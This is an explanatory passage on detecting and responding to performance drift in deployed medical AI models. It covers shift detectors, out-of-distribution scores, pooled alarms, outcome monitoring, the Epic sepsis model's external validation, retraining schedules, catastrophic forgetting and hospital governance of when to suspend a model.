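Testing inputs one by one misses changes in how they combine. If fever used to occur mainly in young patients and now occurs mainly in old ones, the shares of old and feverish patients may both stay the same. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a test that can detect such changes. Engineers label each record "training" or "recent" and train a second model to tell the two apart. They measure its performance by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random recent record as more likely to be recent than a random training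 record. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The second model scored 0.70 on the Australian data, so the later patients clearly differed from those in the training data.

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested another detector on records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their main model predicted death in hospital within two weeks. The detector works in four steps:

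1. Run a model on a reference group of patients and on recent patients.
2. Keep only the model's outputs, which are much simpler to compare than 91 separate inputs.
3. Test whether the two sets of outputs could plausibly have come from the same distribution.
4. Move a 14-day window forward by one day and repeat.

The detector responded to differences in patients' ages, to admissions from nursing homes, and to one hospital ordering two blood tests less often. The model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease dropped by 0.12 with the change in blood testing. The detector found no shift over the pandemic period as a whole but did find one in April 2020, so whether a short disruption is detected can depend on the time window.

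None of these tests could detect the effect of the new pneumonia drug. The inputs are the same as before, and so are the outputs, because the model calculates them from the inputs. A better algorithm would not help, since the data it receives contain no trace of the change. *AEGIS*, a recent system for governing updates to medical AI, likewise measures only changes in the inputs.

The tests can also react to harmless changes. A new scanner might print the hospital's name in the corner of every image, and a test would detect this even if the diagnostic model ignored it. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) reports that earlier detectors raise false alarms of this kind. The paper proves that its own method, D3M, detects harmful shifts from unlabelled data, but only under certain assumptions about how the data change. The pneumonia drug example shows that some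 such assumption is unavoidable.

### Scoring a single unfamiliar input

A pilot approaching a salt flat can't wait for 14 days of data. To check a single input, engineers can use an autoencoder, a network that compresses each input into a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. They train it on the same data as the main model and record how large its rebuilding errors usually are. In service, an unusually large error suggests an unfamiliar input. Another method measures how far an input lies from the nearest training examples, usually by comparing the main network's internal values rather than raw pixels.

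These scores can fail badly because a picture with unfamiliar content can still be simple to describe. In 2018 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained several models on photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable a picture was. The models assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of photograph they were trained on.

Even a detector that scores very well produces mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose one input in 10,000 is outside the tested domain, and a detector catches 99% of these but also flags 1% of ordinary inputs. Out of a million inputs, it correctly flags 99 of the 100 outside the domain and wrongly flags 9,999 of the other 999,900. Only about 1% of its 10,098 alarms are correct.

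### Pooling alarms over time

Counting alarms in batches works much better, provided the change lasts. In a batch of 1,000 ordinary inputs, the same detector raises about ten false alarms on average, and only about one batch in 300 reaches 20. If a hospital buys a new scanner and 2% of its inputs become unfamiliar, the expected count rises to about 30, and roughly 97% of batches reach 20. If batches are flagged at 20 alarms and a change like this is under way in one batch in 100, about three-quarters of the flagged batches contain a real change.

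AEGIS shows the same effect on real data from different hospitals. As batches grew, its AUROC for detecting drift rose from 0.82 to 1.00, and with about 500 patients it detected the change reliably without false alarms.

Pooling can't protect a single patient or flight from an isolated strange input. It also takes time, since a clinic with 50 patients a day needs 20 days to fill a batch of 1,000. The calculation also assumes that false alarms are independent. If one badly adjusted scanner causes 15 of them in a morning, the count can pass 20 without any wider change.

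### Waiting for outcomes

Once outcomes are known, an operator can compare them with the model's predictions and detect a change in p(y|x) directly. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes a proposal by Feng and colleagues to do this with statistical process control, a method from manufacturing. The operator works out how much the error rate normally varies, sets limits around that range, and investigates when the rate falls outside them. A safety performance indicator could use such a limit as its threshold.

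However, outcomes can arrive too late or not at all, and confirming them for an X-ray takes a clinician's time. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) reduce that work by using a second model to predict the labels. Suppose the predicted labels for 10,000 X-rays put the device's error rate at 6%. Clinicians then label a random 200 of them, and on those 200 the error rate is two points higher with the clinicians' labels than with the predicted ones, so the corrected estimate is 8%. The method accounts for the uncertainty in this estimate and limits the chance of a false alarm, even if the operator checks every day.

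Outcomes can also mislead. An alert that prompts effective treatment may look like a false alarm afterwards, and braking triggered by a monitor can look unnecessary when it has prevented a crash. If software reports X-rays as normal without a radiologist, nobody sees the abnormal ones it misses. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays reported this way.

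### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis. Epic had developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

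*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63. It missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts these results and explains that clinicians had not recognised the problem because they see alerts one patient at a time.

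This was not necessarily a decline, because the model may have been no better on its first day at Michigan. The researchers and Epic also defined sepsis differently, as one of the team acknowledged in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. A detector that compared Michigan's patients from month to month could have never raised an alert. Hospitals therefore need to test a model on their own patients before they start monitoring for drift.

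In April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the university paused the sepsis alerts because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that total alerts at 24 hospitals had risen by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. The study did not measure the alerts' accuracy. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker and more of the alerts may have been justified.

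A simple control chart might have given earlier warning. In the eight weeks before the first case, the share of patients with an alert averaged 9.0% and varied little, so the conventional upper limit, three standard deviations above the mean, was 10.3%. The share reached 10.6% in the second week of the pandemic. The number of alerts didn't cross its limit until the fourth week, because there were fewer patients. One hospital's figures would be noisier than the combined figures for 24 hospitals, but the chart requires no outcome data and almost no computing.

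In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems, better than the first version at every site. Over a four-hour horizon, 93 to 97% of scores not followed by sepsis were correctly below the alert threshold. But because sepsis is rare, it still followed only 2 to 4% of the scores above the threshold. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

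### How hospitals monitor, and how fast models decline

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of these hospitals, 79% evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after introducing them, and 58% evaluated or monitored all or most of them. Only about half of the hospitals surveyed answered. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, found that those that did not answer tended to be smaller and more rural, and weighted the answers to compensate.

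A hospital that answered yes might run a daily test or might have checked only once. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, monitoring in radiology often consists of informal feedback, occasional audits and reports of harm. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) write in *State of the AI* that the Mayo Clinic, which has put 17 of its own radiology algorithms into practice, found few published accounts of practical experience to learn from.

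Models do not degrade at a standard rate. Vela and colleagues found degradation in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, but these came from many fields, and *High Time for Pathology AI* warns against reading the figure as the share of medical tools that will get worse. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* followed a sepsis model from 2008–2010 to 2017–2019. In the later period, the model missed one more case of sepsis and raised seven more false alarms per 100 intensive-care patients than it had in the earlier period.

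AUROC, the usual measure of performance, can stay high while a model's predictions become less accurate. In the Australian simulation, the unchanged model's AUROC averaged 0.875 over six years, slightly above its score on the training data. But its forecast of daily bed demand was off by an average of 7.4 beds, at a hospital with about 63 admissions a day. AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients. Overstating every patient's risk by a quarter doesn't change the ranking, but it would lead the hospital to prepare a quarter too many beds.

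Retraining the model every three or six months cut the average error to between 4 and 4.5 beds, with no significant difference between the schedules, but the error still grew over the years. Williams and colleagues suggest this was because each retraining used all the earlier records, so recent changes made up only a small part of the data. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, another simulation, weekly retraining kept the average gap between predicted and actual risk at 3.1 percentage points, compared with 5.2 for a model that was not retrained.

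Subasri and colleagues instead retrained on recent patients only. In their simulation, updates triggered by a detected shift worked better than updates at fixed intervals, and retraining on 60 days of data worked best. They report that AUROC rose by 0.44 over the unchanged model during the pandemic, which is hard to believe because guessing already scores 0.5 and the maximum is 1. Their study is better evidence that such updates can help than of the size of the benefit.

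### Learning in operation as a cure

If periodic retraining always lags behind, a model could instead learn continuously. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones. This happens for the same reason as negative flips, because the ordinary penalty does not protect earlier answers. Subasri and colleagues saw a similar effect between hospitals, where a model did worse at academic hospitals the more data from community hospitals they used to fine-tune it.

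Developers can mix stored old cases into the new data, if privacy rules let them keep the records. Alternatively, they can discourage changes to important parameters. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed this penalty in 2017:

L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is a parameter's old value, and Fᵢ estimates how much the old answers depend on it. A large λ preserves more of the network's earlier learning but leaves it less able to adapt.

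Networks can also lose the ability to learn. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues at the University of Alberta reported in 2023 that a network trained on one image task after another fell from 89% accuracy on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. Resetting a few little-used units from time to time largely prevented the decline. In 2025 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues at MIT found that language models forgot less when they learned a new task by reinforcement learning than from example answers. Even with less forgetting, an authority would still want to know which abilities a model had lost.

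A model can also underestimate risk when it learns from accurate records, as the 1990s pneumonia program did for patients with asthma. Suppose that of 100 patients with a certain pattern of results, 40 would develop sepsis without early treatment. The model flags them all, doctors treat them early, and only 10 develop it. Updating the model on these records will lower its estimate for the pattern from 40% to 10%. If the alert threshold is 15%, the alerts for these patients will stop, and sepsis may return to 40 patients in 100 before further updates raise the estimate again. Recording who received treatment helps, but the model still has to estimate how many patients would have developed sepsis without it.

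Feedback can also be deliberately misleading. In March 2016 Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day because users had got it to post racist messages, partly by exploiting its ability to learn from conversations. Hospital records are harder to manipulate, but payment rules can distort them. If insurers start paying more for sepsis, hospitals may record it more often, and the model will treat the change in billing as a change in how often patients have sepsis.

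Recent medical systems mostly avoid learning in operation. *ReclAIm* (2025), a prototype for medical images, monitors models and retrains them when their performance falls. AEGIS assesses each retrained version before use and approves it, approves it with conditions, sends it to clinicians for review, or rejects it. It has a separate alarm for the version already in service, because rejecting a bad update does not help patients if the current version is also failing.

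### What an alarm should trigger

A detector can be good enough for one use and useless for another, because the right response to an alarm depends first on the consequences of a false alarm. If the feeding-tube software passes 1% of ordinary X-rays to a radiologist without a result, the hospital loses a little time. If a vehicle that makes ten decisions a second hands control to its fallback on 1% of them, it will brake about every ten seconds.

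When a pooled alarm sounds, somebody should find the cause before retraining anything, as *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends.

| Cause | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| A scanner sends images in the wrong format | Repair the connection and leave the model alone |
| A disease has become more common | Adjust the predicted risks |
| The hospital has begun to treat a new group of patients | Exclude that group until the model has been tested on it |
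| A new treatment has changed what the inputs predict | Retrain on cases since the change, then test again |
| Unknown, and errors could cause serious harm | Suspend the model and use the fallback |

Adjusting predicted risks can be quick. If a disease rises from 2% to 4% of patients and is otherwise unchanged, the odds for each patient roughly double, so a predicted risk of 10% becomes about 18%. If clinicians can manage without a model's warnings, it is usually safer to suspend them while someone investigates. Withdrawing a model permanently makes sense if retraining can't restore its approved performance, or if nobody has the resources to keep checking it.

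Researchers have not settled which measurements should trigger which response. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* lists this as a question for future studies. The people who run a system should still set warning and stop thresholds before they introduce it, because agreeing on them is harder during a crisis.

Three-quarters of the hospitals in the 2024 survey said that several bodies were accountable for evaluating their models, and about a quarter named four. Sharing responsibility may improve the evaluation, but it can delay a decision to switch a model off. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends that manufacturers and hospitals explicitly divide their monitoring duties when they agree a purchase.

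The hospital should have the power to stop a model at once, because its staff see the harm first, and it should name one person on each shift who can do so. Before a restart, the manufacturer should have to show that the cause is understood and that the repaired version works on that hospital's patients, because the manufacturer can compare results across hospitals and is often the only party able to retrain the model. The hospital should then decide whether to switch the model back on.
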